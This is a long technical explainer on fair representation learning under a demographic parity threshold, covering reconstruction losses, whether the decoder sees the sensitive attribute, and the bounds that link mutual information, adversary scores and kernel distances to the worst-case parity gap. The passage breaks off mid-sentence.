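# Fair representation learning with reconstruction losses under a demographic parity threshold

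## What a fair representation is and the objective that produces one

A fair representation is a recoding of data about people that keeps as much information as possible while making it hard to infer which group each person belongs to. The attribute that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age band, is called the sensitive attribute, S, and most of the theory gives it two values, 0 and 1. The field began with *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) by Zemel, Wu and colleagues, and researchers now apply its methods to census tables, medical images and text.

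One standard method jointly trains an encoder, which turns a person's features X into a representation Z, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs X from Z. Training minimizes the reconstruction error subject to a cap on how differently any later decision based on Z could treat the two groups. The user sets the cap in advance, for example at 0.10. Most of the practical difficulty is in measuring how much the cap worsens reconstruction and checking whether the trained encoder satisfies it.

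### Data released for unknown uses

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, illustrate the setting with lending. A credit bureau prepares the data, a bank decides who gets credit, and a government authority oversees fair use of the data. The bureau runs every record through the encoder and gives the bank only the encoded records, on which the bank can train any lending model it likes. The bureau doesn't need to know who repaid and who defaulted, information the bank may treat as proprietary.

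Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, give a legal motive for fair representations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation holds the "data controller", the organisation that sets the purposes of processing, accountable for discriminatory use of the data. The controller cannot know beforehand which algorithms an outside processor will run, so it cannot write a contract with instructions that keep them all fair. It could avoid this problem by releasing only data that no algorithm could use to discriminate by much.

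*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who uses the data to make accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, from an adversarial vendor, who uses it to discriminate deliberately. Protecting against the adversarial vendor also protects against the indifferent one, because accidental discrimination cannot exceed the most that deliberate discrimination could achieve. Guarding against one particular model gives weaker protection. *KINDER* (2026), which presents a method for erasing group information from representations, notes that a fairness constraint tuned to one task may not transfer to another.

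Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, regard this separation of roles as the only advantage unique to fair representations. For a single known decision, they think better-understood methods may be preferable, partly because neural representations are hard to interpret and other models do at least as well on tabular data. So the case for a fair representation is strongest when whoever is responsible for the data will pass it to others.

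### Why deleting S is not enough

Deleting the column S before releasing a dataset does not remove the information about S, because other columns carry it too. The usual example is postcode, which correlates with ethnicity in the United States and elsewhere. In redlining, lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race or class. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, cites a newer case. When Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, it excluded predominantly black postcodes in some cities.

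US courts recognised the problem before machine learning researchers did. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court stopped an employer from hiring on intelligence tests and high-school diplomas, both of which largely correlated with race, regardless of whether the employer looked at race directly. Feldman and colleagues turned this into a test that measures how well the protected attribute can be predicted from the remaining columns. They also found that better classifiers made more sensitive detectors, so a weak check can pass data that a stronger one would fail.

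In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary classifier to predict income on Adult, a census dataset, without giving it the sensitive attribute S as an input. Separate models recovered S from the classifier's internal representation with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The removal method that worked best in their comparison lowered the score to 0.58. To hide S, data holders must first collect it, at least for a training sample, because otherwise they cannot measure what the other columns reveal about it.

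### Why reconstruction stands in for usefulness

If the data holder knew the task, it could train the encoder so that Z predicts the task's label. Without a label, it usually measures Z's usefulness by how well a decoder can reconstruct X from Z. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, use a loss with separate terms for reconstruction, dependence on S and label prediction. They drop the label term when there is no specific task, and say that the reconstruction term is unnecessary when nobody intends to reuse the representation.

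Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, give the choice a formal basis. They measure usefulness by mutual information, a quantity (here in nats) that says how much knowing one variable tells about another and that equals zero when the two are independent. For any decoder that sees Z and S, and a reconstruction loss equal to the average negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the true X,

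I(X; Z | S) ≥ H(X | S) − reconstruction loss.

The entropy of the features within each group, H(X | S), is fixed by the data, so any reduction in the loss raises the lower bound on the information Z contains about X.

McNamara and colleagues argue that accurate reconstruction helps preserve fairness between individuals. Suppose that cleaned records have the same columns as the originals and lie within a distance r of them for all but 5 per cent of people. If a decision rule treats similar people similarly on the original data, it also does so on the cleaned records, with an extra tolerance of 2r, for all but 10 per cent of pairs, because a pair can fail only if at least one member's record is badly rebuilt.

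Reconstruction is only a proxy for usefulness in later prediction tasks, and it can be a poor one. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) warn that when S correlates with the label a later task predicts, an encoder trained without that label may produce a representation that is random or degenerate with respect to it. But in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their method with and without a task label on Adult and on a dataset of patient records, and the label brought only a slight improvement, which they call insignificant. On a third dataset they gave every method the label because the task was difficult, so the comparison doesn't cover harder tasks.

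### The parity gap and its worst case

Write t for the encoder, so that Z = t(X), and g for the decoder. The reconstruction loss is the average error between X and g(Z). A decision rule f takes Z and returns 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). Its demographic parity gap is the difference between the approval rates of the two groups:

Δ(f, t) = | P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 0) |

The worst-case parity gap is the largest value that any rule could reach, or strictly the supremum, the least upper bound:

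Δ*(t) = sup over all f of Δ(f, t)

Two lines show that nobody who uses only Z can exceed it:

1. Anyone who decides from Z alone applies some function f from representations to {0, 1}.
2. Δ*(t) is the supremum over all such functions, so Δ(f, t) ≤ Δ*(t).

The guarantee holds however the user arrived at f, even if the user trained it on labels the data holder never saw or designed it to discriminate. Randomized rules cannot produce a larger gap, because each is an average of deterministic rules. The guarantee covers only rules that use Z alone, so it no longer applies if a bank joins Z to postcodes from its own files. When Z has the same distribution in both groups, Δ* is 0 and every rule on Z gives both groups the same approval rate, which Parikh and colleagues state as their first proposition.

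A small case makes the definition concrete. Let the encoder give each person one of three codes, with these frequencies:

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group S = 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group S = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A rule that approves only code C accepts 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, a gap of 0.10. No other combination of codes gives a larger gap, so Δ* is 0.10. Δ* also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the rows, (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 2. Madras and colleagues define Δ* as the statistical distance (or total variation distance) between the two groups' representations.

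### The worst-case gap as an error rate

With a continuous Z of many dimensions nobody can try every rule. What makes Δ* workable is that it is a restatement of how well one can predict S from Z. Treat the output of f as a guess at S. Its balanced error rate is the average of its error rates in the two groups:

BER(f) = ½ [ P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 0) + P(f(Z) = 0 | S = 1) ]

Replacing P(f(Z) = 0 | S = 1) by 1 − P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 1) gives

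BER(f) = ½ [ 1 − ( P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 0) ) ]

The inner bracket is the parity gap before taking the absolute value. Swapping every 1 for a 0 in f reverses its sign, so the largest absolute gap is also the largest signed gap, and it belongs to the rule with the lowest balanced error. Calling that lowest error BER*,

Δ*(t) = 1 − 2 × BER*(t)

Balanced accuracy is one minus balanced error. If the best predictor of S from Z has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, then BER* is 0.45 and Δ* is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 gives a Δ* of 0.50, and perfect prediction gives a Δ* of 1. In the three-code example, guessing "group 1" for code C and "group 0" otherwise is right for 30 per cent of group 1 and 80 per cent of group 0, which averages to the same balanced accuracy of 0.55.

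Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If 90 per cent of people belong to group 0, a predictor that always guesses group 0 is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it treats everyone alike and so has a gap of zero. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, which is consistent with that gap.

Feldman and colleagues used the identity for single decision rules. McNamara and colleagues proved the bound for every decision made from the cleaned data and identified the rule that attains it, which is to guess S = 1 whenever the probability of S = 1 given Z is at least as high as that group's share of the population. In practice, a data holder trains an adversary, also called an auditor, to predict S from Z and estimates Δ* from its error. The trained adversary is rarely the best possible one, so its score on the true distribution can only understate Δ*. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers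 of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warned that users with stronger models than the data holder's may recover information the data holder believed it had removed.

### The constrained problem

Gitiaux and Rangwala combine these pieces into one optimisation problem:

minimise over t and g: L_rec(g, t, D_n)  subject to  Δ_n(t) ≤ ε

D_n is a sample of n people with their features and values of S, and L_rec is the reconstruction loss on that sample. The form of L_rec depends on the type of data. Δ_n(t) is the estimated worst-case gap, the largest gap that auditors built from n records can reach, and it may be smaller than Δ*(t). The user sets the parity threshold ε beforehand.

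Two extreme encoders show why the problem needs both a reconstruction loss and a demographic parity threshold. Suppose a dataset has a single yes/no column recording whether a person lives north of the river. The two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 0 live there, so 55 per cent of all people do.

- The identity encoder sets Z = X. The decoder copies Z and the loss is 0. A rule that approves northerners has a gap of 0.50, which is also Δ*, so whatever the column gives away about S passes straight through. In a richer file, where the columns together determine S, Δ* would be 1.
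- The constant encoder gives everyone the same Z. Every rule must then treat everyone alike and Δ* is 0. But the decoder can do no better than answer 0.55 for each person, and its mean squared error is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, the whole variance of the column. Users learn nothing about anyone.

With ε = 0.10, the identity encoder violates the constraint, and the constant encoder satisfies it but is useless. With ε at 0.50 or more, the constraint has no effect on this file, and the identity encoder is optimal. Without the reconstruction term, a constant representation fully solves the fairness problem, which is why Edwards and Storkey call it the trivial solution.

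Any one-to-one encoder leaks as much about S as the identity encoder, however scrambled its output looks, because a user could in principle undo it and apply any rule that works on X. Cerrato and colleagues prove that a deterministic network made of one-to-one layers preserves all the mutual information between X and S. To meet a threshold that X itself violates, an encoder must therefore give some people with different values of X the same representation, or add noise.

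### How the formulation developed

In 2013 Zemel and colleagues already combined the two competing goals, mapping each person to a set of prototypes and minimising a weighted sum of a parity term, a squared reconstruction error and a label loss. In 2015 Louizos and colleagues applied the idea to the variational autoencoder, a neural encoder and decoder with random codes, and Edwards and Storkey added an adversary that tries to predict S. Madras and colleagues then chose the adversary's objective so that its best achievable value bounds the parity gap of every later classifier. All of these methods use weights, from which the user cannot tell how large a gap to expect. In 2019 Song and colleagues replaced the weights with an explicit limit on the mutual information between Z and S. They showed that the earlier methods approximate the same problem with the multipliers (λ, the weights on the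 constraints) held fixed, so users had to search for the multipliers that gave the fairness they wanted. A year later Gitiaux and Rangwala limited the parity gap itself, although they too train with a multiplier. The most recent work accounts for the difference between the sample and the population. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, and Luo and colleagues, in a fuller 2025 paper, require Δ* ≤ ε to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user sets both ε and the failure probability δ. Their algorithm can return "No Solution Found" when the data do not support the guarantee. The proof assumes an optimal adversary, which they approximate with a trained one.

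## Choosing the reconstruction loss and what the decoder may see

The constrained problem does not specify the form of the reconstruction loss. An encoder that must discard information to meet the threshold tends to discard whatever increases the loss least, so the choice of loss affects which facts about people Z retains. The data holder must also decide whether the decoder receives S along with Z, which can change the loss more than any choice of error formula.

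### What each loss makes the encoder keep

Squared error adds up (x − x̂)² over the columns, where x̂ is the rebuilt value. Edwards and Storkey use it, as does Knobbout (2022) in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*. In Knobbout's method, the user caps the adversary's score, for example at 60 per cent accuracy, and minimises squared error among the encoders that pass. Under this loss, a column matters in proportion to its variance. Suppose a dataset records income in thousands of dollars, with a standard deviation of 20, and age in decades, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Losing income adds 400 to the loss and losing age adds 2.25, so a small representation will hold income and little else. Rescaling every column to variance 1 removes the dependence on units but makes a trivial column count as much as an important one.

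Cross-entropy suits categorical columns. The decoder outputs a probability for each category, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true one. A decoder with no information about a person can still output the overall frequencies, so its average loss on a column need not exceed the column's entropy. That is 0.69 nats for an evenly split yes/no column and 0.056 nats for one in which 1 per cent of people answer yes. An encoder with limited capacity can therefore reduce the loss about twelve times as much by encoding the balanced column, and a rare disability or diagnosis may be among the first things it leaves out. Louizos and colleagues converted their fairness datasets to yes/no columns and used cross-entropy throughout.

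Most tables mix numbers and categories. In *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026) average the squared error over the numeric columns, average the cross-entropy over the categorical ones, and add the two averages. They report much better column distributions than with the older practice of numbering the categories and applying squared error, under which the best prediction for someone equally likely to be in category 1 or 3 is category 2. However, in a table with 2 numeric and 20 categorical columns, averaging gives each numeric column ten times the weight of each categorical one. Their autoencoder has no parity constraint, because the system generates synthetic records and relies instead on how it samples S.

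Log-likelihood puts both kinds of column on one scale. The decoder outputs a probability distribution, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the true record. For a category this is cross-entropy. For a numeric column that the decoder models as normal with variance σ², it is

(x − x̂)² / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²),

which is squared error with a weight. If training also fits σ², a column with mean squared error D costs ½ ln(2πeD), and halving D gains 0.35 nats whatever the units. The drawback is that the gain has no limit as D approaches 0, so one column that the decoder can rebuild almost perfectly may dominate the loss.

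### The information bound and the variational autoencoder

Log-likelihood also has a direct meaning in terms of information. The bound of Song and colleagues, under which a lower loss guarantees more information about X given S, follows in three steps:

1. By definition, I(X; Z | S) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S).
2. For any decoder that takes Z and S, the average negative log-probability of X equals H(X | Z, S) plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the decoder's distribution is from the true one. KL divergence is never negative.
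3. The loss is therefore at least H(X | Z, S). Substituting it into step 1 gives I(X; Z | S) ≥ H(X | S) − loss.

The slack in the bound is exactly the decoder's misfit, so a poor decoder makes a good representation look worse than it is.

Song and colleagues then drop H(X | S), reasoning that entropy is never negative. This is safe only when X is discrete. A column that is uniform between 0 and 0.1 in both groups has density 10 and entropy ln 0.1 = −2.30 nats. A decoder that ignores Z and always outputs the correct density has a log-likelihood of +2.30, so without H(X | S) the formula gives 2.30 nats of information even when Z is constant. Including H(X | S) gives the correct value, 0. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) keeps the term. It doesn't affect training, but it does affect any figure that a data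 holder reports.

A variational autoencoder adds a second term to the loss. Its encoder outputs a distribution of codes for each person, and the term is the average KL divergence between that distribution and a fixed prior, usually a standard normal. This term equals I(Z; X, S) plus another non-negative divergence, and I(Z; X, S) = I(Z; S) + I(X; Z | S). The KL term is therefore an upper bound on I(X; Z | S), the information that the reconstruction term increases. In one run on the Adult census data, Song and colleagues capped the KL term at 10 nats. It settled at 9.95, and the representation held an estimated 9.94 nats about X given S. Using the KL term alone to hold I(Z; S) under 0.1 nats would also limit the information about everything else to 0.1 nats. Song and colleagues therefore add an adversary, which limits information about S more directly.

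At a weight of 1, which Louizos and colleagues use, the sum of the two terms cannot fall below H(X | S). If the decoder models each group's distribution of X perfectly, a constant Z reaches that minimum, so the loss does not favor an informative code. Their less powerful decoder treats columns as independent given Z and S, so it needs Z to model how the columns vary together.

Gupta and colleagues put the same terms to another use. If the encoder does not take S as an input, then I(Z; S) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | S), and substituting the two bounds gives

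I(Z; S) ≤ KL term + reconstruction loss − H(X | S).

A variational autoencoder whose decoder receives S already limits leakage to some degree. But Gupta and colleagues prefer to avoid a decoder, because it needs an explicit distribution for X and either a complex model or the assumption of independent columns. They train a scoring function to match each record with its own code among the codes of other people in the same group, and its success gives a lower bound on I(X; Z | S). On Adult, their reconstruction-based variant kept accuracy high but left large parity gaps, while the matching variant reached smaller gaps. Their explanation is that a decoder works only if Z preserves most of the data. Matching does not help a data holder who has to release reconstructed records.

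### Whether the decoder receives S

Suppose two groups are the same size and X is normal with variance 1 in each, with mean −1 in group 0 and +1 in group 1. The total variance of X is 2. Releasing X gives a worst-case parity gap Δ* of 0.68. If the encoder subtracts each person's group mean, Z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so Z is independent of S and Δ* is 0.

A decoder that receives S can add the group mean back and reconstruct X exactly. A decoder without S can only use 0, the average of the two group means, so its reconstruction is off by 1 for everybody and its squared error is 1, half the total variance.

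If Z is independent of S, a decoder that isn't given S has a mean squared error of at least 1, whatever the encoder. Its output has the same mean m in both groups, and the error within a group is at least the squared distance between m and that group's mean. Averaged over the groups, this lower bound is ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 − m)² = 1 + m².

The encoder's access to S matters too. In this example an encoder without S could release the absolute value of X, which has the same distribution in both groups because they mirror each other. All the encoders below have a Δ* of 0:

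| Encoder | Encoder needs S | Error if decoder has S | Error if decoder lacks S |
|---|---|---|---|
| X minus the group mean | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute value of X | no | 0.27 | 2 |
| Constant | no | 1 | 2 |

The perfect score in the first row is an instance of the functional representation lemma, which Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) state in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*. For any pair of variables S and X, some Z exists that is independent of S and determines X exactly when combined with S. If X takes finitely many values, Z needs at most |S|(|X| − 1) + 1 codes, where |S| and |X| are the numbers of possible values of S and X.

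Consider again the file with one column recording who lives north of the river, 80 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 0. The lemma allows three codes:

| Code | Share of each group | Meaning in group 0 | Meaning in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | south | south |
| b | 0.5 | south | north |
| c | 0.3 | north | north |

In group 1, the encoder gives northerners b with probability 0.625 and otherwise c, and it always gives southerners a. In group 0, it gives southerners a with probability 2/7 and otherwise b, and it always gives northerners c. The codes have the same frequencies in both groups. Code and group together always determine the region. Without S, the decoder's best prediction for the half of people with code b is 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, about half the column's variance of 0.2475.

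To apply the lemma in practice, the encoder needs S for every new person, not only for the training sample. Without S, the encoder may have to discard everything, as Zamani and colleagues show for a class of cases that includes the river file. Let p be the probability that a northerner gets a given code, and q the probability that a southerner gets it. The code's share is 0.8p + 0.2q in group 1 and 0.3p + 0.7q in group 0. These shares are equal only if p = q. If p = q for every code, Z contains no information about where anyone lives.

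The size of Z also limits reconstruction. Rebuilding X exactly from Z and S requires Z to have an entropy of at least H(X | S), which is 0.56 nats in the river file; the three codes use 1.03. If Z is too small to reach H(X | S), it loses information even when both networks receive S, and training may not find the ideal Z anyway. But if Z is large enough and both networks receive S, perfect parity need not worsen reconstruction. A reported increase in reconstruction loss from meeting ε therefore means little unless the source also specifies which networks received S and how large Z was.

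Leaving S out of the decoder also conflicts with the parity constraint during training. If the encoder doesn't take S, I(X; Z) = I(X; Z | S) + I(Z; S). Training a decoder without S rewards both terms, including the information about S that the constraint is meant to remove. Song and colleagues condition on S to avoid rewarding that information.

Giving S to the decoder also carries the risk that Z may be useful only in combination with S, which Gupta and colleagues describe in terms of predicting a label. Suppose X and S are independent coin flips and the encoder sets Z to 1 when they differ. A decoder with S can rebuild X perfectly, but Z alone is independent of X and therefore useless to a bank that receives only Z. Z can be more informative about X with S than without it only if the encoder takes S, since otherwise I(X; Z | S) cannot exceed I(X; Z). A data holder whose encoder takes S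 should therefore also train a decoder without S and report both reconstruction errors.

Published systems differ on these choices:

| System | Encoder takes S | Decoder takes S | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louizos and colleagues | yes | yes | log-likelihood of yes/no columns |
| Edwards and Storkey | no | no | squared error |
| Madras and colleagues | optional | yes | squared error or similar |
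| Song and colleagues | yes | yes | log-likelihood |
| Gupta and colleagues, reconstruction variant | no | yes | log-likelihood |
| Knobbout | no | no | squared error |
| Nagesh and colleagues | no | yes | squared error plus cross-entropy |

Later papers do not always describe a decoder's inputs correctly. When Song and colleagues fit earlier work into their framework, they describe Edwards and Storkey's decoder as taking S, but in the original paper it takes only the representation.

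Whether the decoder should take S may depend on what the data holder plans to release. The parity guarantee covers every function of Z, including the output of a decoder that takes only Z, but not the output of a decoder that also takes S. In the example with two normal groups, a decoder that takes S outputs X itself, which has a gap of 0.68. Knobbout mentions releasing the rebuilt records when users need the original columns, and the guarantee covers those records because his decoder takes only Z. If the decoder does take S, the holder can give it the same value of S for everyone, which makes the output a function of Z again.

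### Unequal loss between groups

A low average loss can hide a high loss for a small group. Suppose that group 1 in the normal example makes up 90 per cent of the population. The encoder still subtracts the group means, and Δ* is still 0. The best decoder without S adds the overall mean, 0.8, to every Z. Its squared error is 0.04 for each person in group 1 and 3.24 for each person in group 0, which is 81 times as high. The average error is only 0.36, compared with a total variance of 1.36.

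Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found a milder imbalance without any parity constraint. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data onto the few directions that give the lowest squared error. On a standard set of face photographs, it reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's, even when the sample contained equal numbers of each. With 20 dimensions, the difference was about 10 per cent of the total reconstruction error.

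Their "fair PCA" measures each group's excess error, meaning its error above what the best projection for that group alone would give, and minimises the larger excess. It doesn't equalise the raw errors because some groups are inherently harder to compress, and minimising the larger raw error could damage one group's records without improving the other's. With two groups, the excesses are equal at the optimum. Their algorithm needs at most d + 1 dimensions to match the best value possible with d. On the faces, women's excess error fell and men's rose. They use one projection for everyone because separate projections raise legal and ethical concerns. An encoder that subtracts group means may raise similar concerns.

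This kind of fair PCA does not hide S, and Samadi and colleagues say they do not aim to. Releasing X unchanged gives both groups an excess error of 0, so it is perfectly fair in their sense, but its Δ* is 0.68 in the normal example. Other researchers use "fair PCA" to mean projections that make the groups hard to tell apart, which is a way to meet a parity constraint.

*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) chooses directions one by one, so that a user can shorten the representation later by dropping the last ones. Each direction minimises the largest of the groups' excess reconstruction errors at that step. For two groups, the method solves each step exactly and equalises the sum of these excesses over all steps, though not necessarily the excess that Samadi and colleagues define. For eight dimensions, it took 0.7 seconds on a criminal-justice dataset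 where an earlier exact-style solver took 143 seconds, but the older solver was faster on a credit dataset. With three or four groups, the losses were no longer equal.

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, study how much this protection raises the overall error. They minimise the overall error plus a multiplier times the largest excess error of any group. Under a condition on the data, a small multiplier reduces the largest excess, relative to ordinary PCA, in proportion to the multiplier but raises the overall error only in proportion to the multiplier's square. Halving a small reduction in the largest excess therefore cuts the rise in overall error to about a quarter. When the condition fails, a small multiplier changes nothing. On movement-sensor records from a US health survey, the worst-served group gained substantially with little increase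 in overall error.

Neither this result nor the earlier algorithms limit Δ*. A data holder who wants both properties has to cap each group's error as well as the parity gap, and report each group's loss separately.

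## Choosing the parity measure and the threshold

Users cannot compute Δ* directly because a trained encoder supplies only samples of Z, not the two groups' densities. Training therefore caps a substitute. Every substitute below equals 0 when Z has the same distribution in both groups. But a user can turn ε into a cap only if a small value of the substitute guarantees a small Δ*, and several popular substitutes do not guarantee this.

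In an example used for comparison, two groups are the same size, and Z is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 and mean −0.126 in group 0 and +0.126 in group 1. The rule that separates the groups best accepts everyone with Z above 0. It accepts 55 per cent of group 1 and 45 per cent of group 0, so Δ* is 0.10.

### The adversary's score

Madras and colleagues score an adversary h, which guesses S from Z, by

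score(h) = P(h(Z) = 0 | S = 0) + P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − 1

This score is 1 − 2 × BER(h), so the best adversary's score is exactly Δ*, and a threshold of 0.10 on the gap is a cap of 0.10 on the score. They prove that the best adversary's score is an upper bound on the gap of every later rule. An adversary that copies a rule, or guesses its opposite if the rule favours group 0, scores that rule's gap, and the best adversary scores at least as high.

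The choice of parity measure matters when one group is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 10 per cent of the population, and the encoder gives code B to 90 per cent of group 1 and 50 per cent of group 0. A rule that approves everyone with code B has a demographic parity gap of 0.40. But only one in six people with code B belongs to group 1, so an adversary that maximises ordinary accuracy predicts group 0 for everyone and does not detect this gap.

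Luo and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which the gap of a yes/no rule is the absolute covariance between its decisions and S, divided by the variance of S. The variance is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.09 for a 90/10 split, so a gap of 0.10 corresponds to covariances of 0.025 and 0.009, respectively.

A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on Δ*. Gupta and colleagues examined representations that had seemed safe because a classifier trained on Z could not predict S. After they rescaled the columns of Z in the standard way, a model no more complex than the original adversary could easily predict S. Rescaling is one-to-one and cannot change Δ*, so the original Z already contained the information about S.

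### Mutual information

Mutual information compares the distribution of Z within each group, P₀ or P₁, with its distribution in the whole population, P_Z:

I(Z; S) = P(S = 0) × KL(P₀ ‖ P_Z) + P(S = 1) × KL(P₁ ‖ P_Z)

It is 0 only if Z and S are independent. Earlier researchers penalised it on the argument that no decision can hold more information about S than Z does. As Gupta and colleagues point out, that argument alone implies nothing about the parity gap. They proved the missing link. A simplified version for two equal groups runs as follows:

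1. P_Z is the average of P₀ and P₁, so the total variation distance from either group to P_Z is half the distance between the groups, or Δ*/2.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Each KL term is therefore at least 2 × (Δ*/2)² = Δ*²/2.
3. I(Z; S) is the average of the two terms, so it is also at least Δ*²/2. Rearranging gives Δ* ≤ √(2 I(Z; S)).

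A cap of 0.1 nats therefore guarantees only that Δ* is at most √0.2, or about 0.45. Guaranteeing that Δ* is at most 0.10 requires a cap of 0.10²/2 = 0.005 nats, twenty times lower.

For unequal groups, let π be the share of group 1. The distances to P_Z become πΔ* for group 0 and (1 − π)Δ* for group 1, and the weighted sum in step 3 becomes 2π(1 − π)Δ*². Hence

Δ* ≤ √( I(Z; S) / (2π(1 − π)) )

| Threshold ε | Cap in nats, equal groups | Cap in nats, 90/10 split |
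|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.00045 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0018 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |

With more than two groups, the gap is usually defined as the largest difference between any pair. The same steps show that the gap between groups i and j, with shares πᵢ and πⱼ, is at most √( I(Z; S) (πᵢ + πⱼ) / (2πᵢπⱼ) ). Gupta and colleagues test on patient records with nine age groups. If nine groups were equal in size, I(Z; S) would have to be capped at about 0.0011 nats for this bound to guarantee a threshold of 0.10.

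### How loose the information bound is

The constant in the bound cannot be improved much. An encoder that outputs one of two codes, giving the first to 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, has a Δ* of 0.10 and 0.00501 nats of information about S. But many representations with the same Δ* hold far more information about S. For example, an encoder that reveals the group of 10 per cent of people and gives everyone else the same code also has a Δ* of 0.10, but its I(Z; S) is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069 nats, about fourteen times the cap.

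This second encoder is the extreme case. The two groups' distributions of Z always share a common part of mass 1 − Δ*, which carries no information about S. The rest can carry at most the entropy H(S), so I(Z; S) is at most Δ* × H(S). For equal groups, mutual information of 0.1 nats is therefore compatible with any Δ* from 0.14 to about 0.44.

Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that the bound was too loose to be practical. They took a plot by Gupta and colleagues for the Adult census data, in which a representation with about 0.035 nats of information had an observed gap of about 0.15. Gupta and colleagues' formula would allow only 0.0025 nats for a threshold of 0.15. Two things qualify the fourteenfold difference:

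- Gupta and colleagues bound the gap by the whole integral of |p₁ − p₀|, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' densities, although no gap can exceed half of it. Correcting this raises the allowance to 0.010 nats.
- The observed gap of 0.15 comes from particular classifiers. At 0.035 nats, the corrected formula still permits a Δ* of 0.28 on Adult, and other rules on the same representation might have come closer to that.

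Estimating I(Z; S) adds further slack. Luo and colleagues bounded it with the KL term of a variational autoencoder, which they could compute with certainty but which also limits all the information Z holds about X. With ε at 0.2 on Adult, they held that term under 0.0044 nats. The guarantee held, but the representation predicted poorly and the gaps stayed near 0, far below the 0.2 allowed. They also tried the tighter estimate that Gupta and colleagues obtain by matching records to codes. It tended to understate I(Z; S), so capping it does not guarantee that the gap stays within ε.

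### A cap at every value of Z

The encoder that exposes one person in ten meets a threshold of 0.10, which may surprise a data holder who thinks of parity as a kind of privacy. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, rule such encoders out by requiring, for every value z of the representation,

Σₛ (P(S = s | Z = z) − P(S = s))² / P(S = s) ≤ κ²

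With two equal groups, this keeps P(S = 1 | Z = z) within κ/2 of one half. Δ* is twice the average distance of that probability from one half, so Δ* ≤ κ. Setting κ to 0.10 guarantees that Δ* meets the threshold of 0.10 and that nobody's group can be inferred from their code with more than 55 per cent certainty.

The requirement is stricter than a limit on the average, so meeting it can remove more of the useful information. Zamani and colleagues give simple designs for small κ, but these assume that X takes only as many values as S, so they don't apply to ordinary tabular data.

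### Distances that are easier to train on

Mutual information and adversaries are awkward to optimise, so several methods instead penalise a distance between the two groups' samples. These penalties have simple formulas, but their values have no fixed relation to Δ*.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** Louizos and colleagues added this penalty to their variational autoencoder. For independent draws Z₀ and Z₀′ from group 0 and Z₁ and Z₁′ from group 1,

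MMD² = E k(Z₀, Z₀′) + E k(Z₁, Z₁′) − 2 E k(Z₀, Z₁)

The kernel k measures similarity and is usually exp(−γ‖a − b‖²). With this kernel, MMD is 0 only if Z has the same distribution in both groups. A non-zero MMD limits how much the groups' average scores can differ for smooth functions of Z, but not for yes/no rules. If everyone in group 0 has Z = 0 and everyone in group 1 has Z = 0.01, then with γ = 1 the MMD is 0.014, but a cut-off at 0.005 separates the groups perfectly, so Δ* is 1.

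**Distance covariance.** Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, use the standard definition, which checks whether pairs of people who differ in S also tend to lie further apart in Z:

DC = E ‖Z − Z′‖ |S − S′| − 2 E ‖Z − Z′‖ |S − S″| + E ‖Z − Z′‖ × E |S − S′|

The primes mark independent draws of a person. DC is 0 exactly when Z and S are independent. The gap in average score is provably at most M√DC / (2π(1 − π)), where M limits how sharply the score may change with Z. In the example with Δ* of 0.10, the bound is 0.13 × M. A yes/no cut-off changes abruptly, so its bound needs an extra term for the error of approximating it by a smooth score. A closer approximation reduces that error but needs a larger M.

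Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, also call their penalty distance covariance, but it compares densities, not distances between people. Their method, FairDisCo, adds to a variational autoencoder's loss a multiple of
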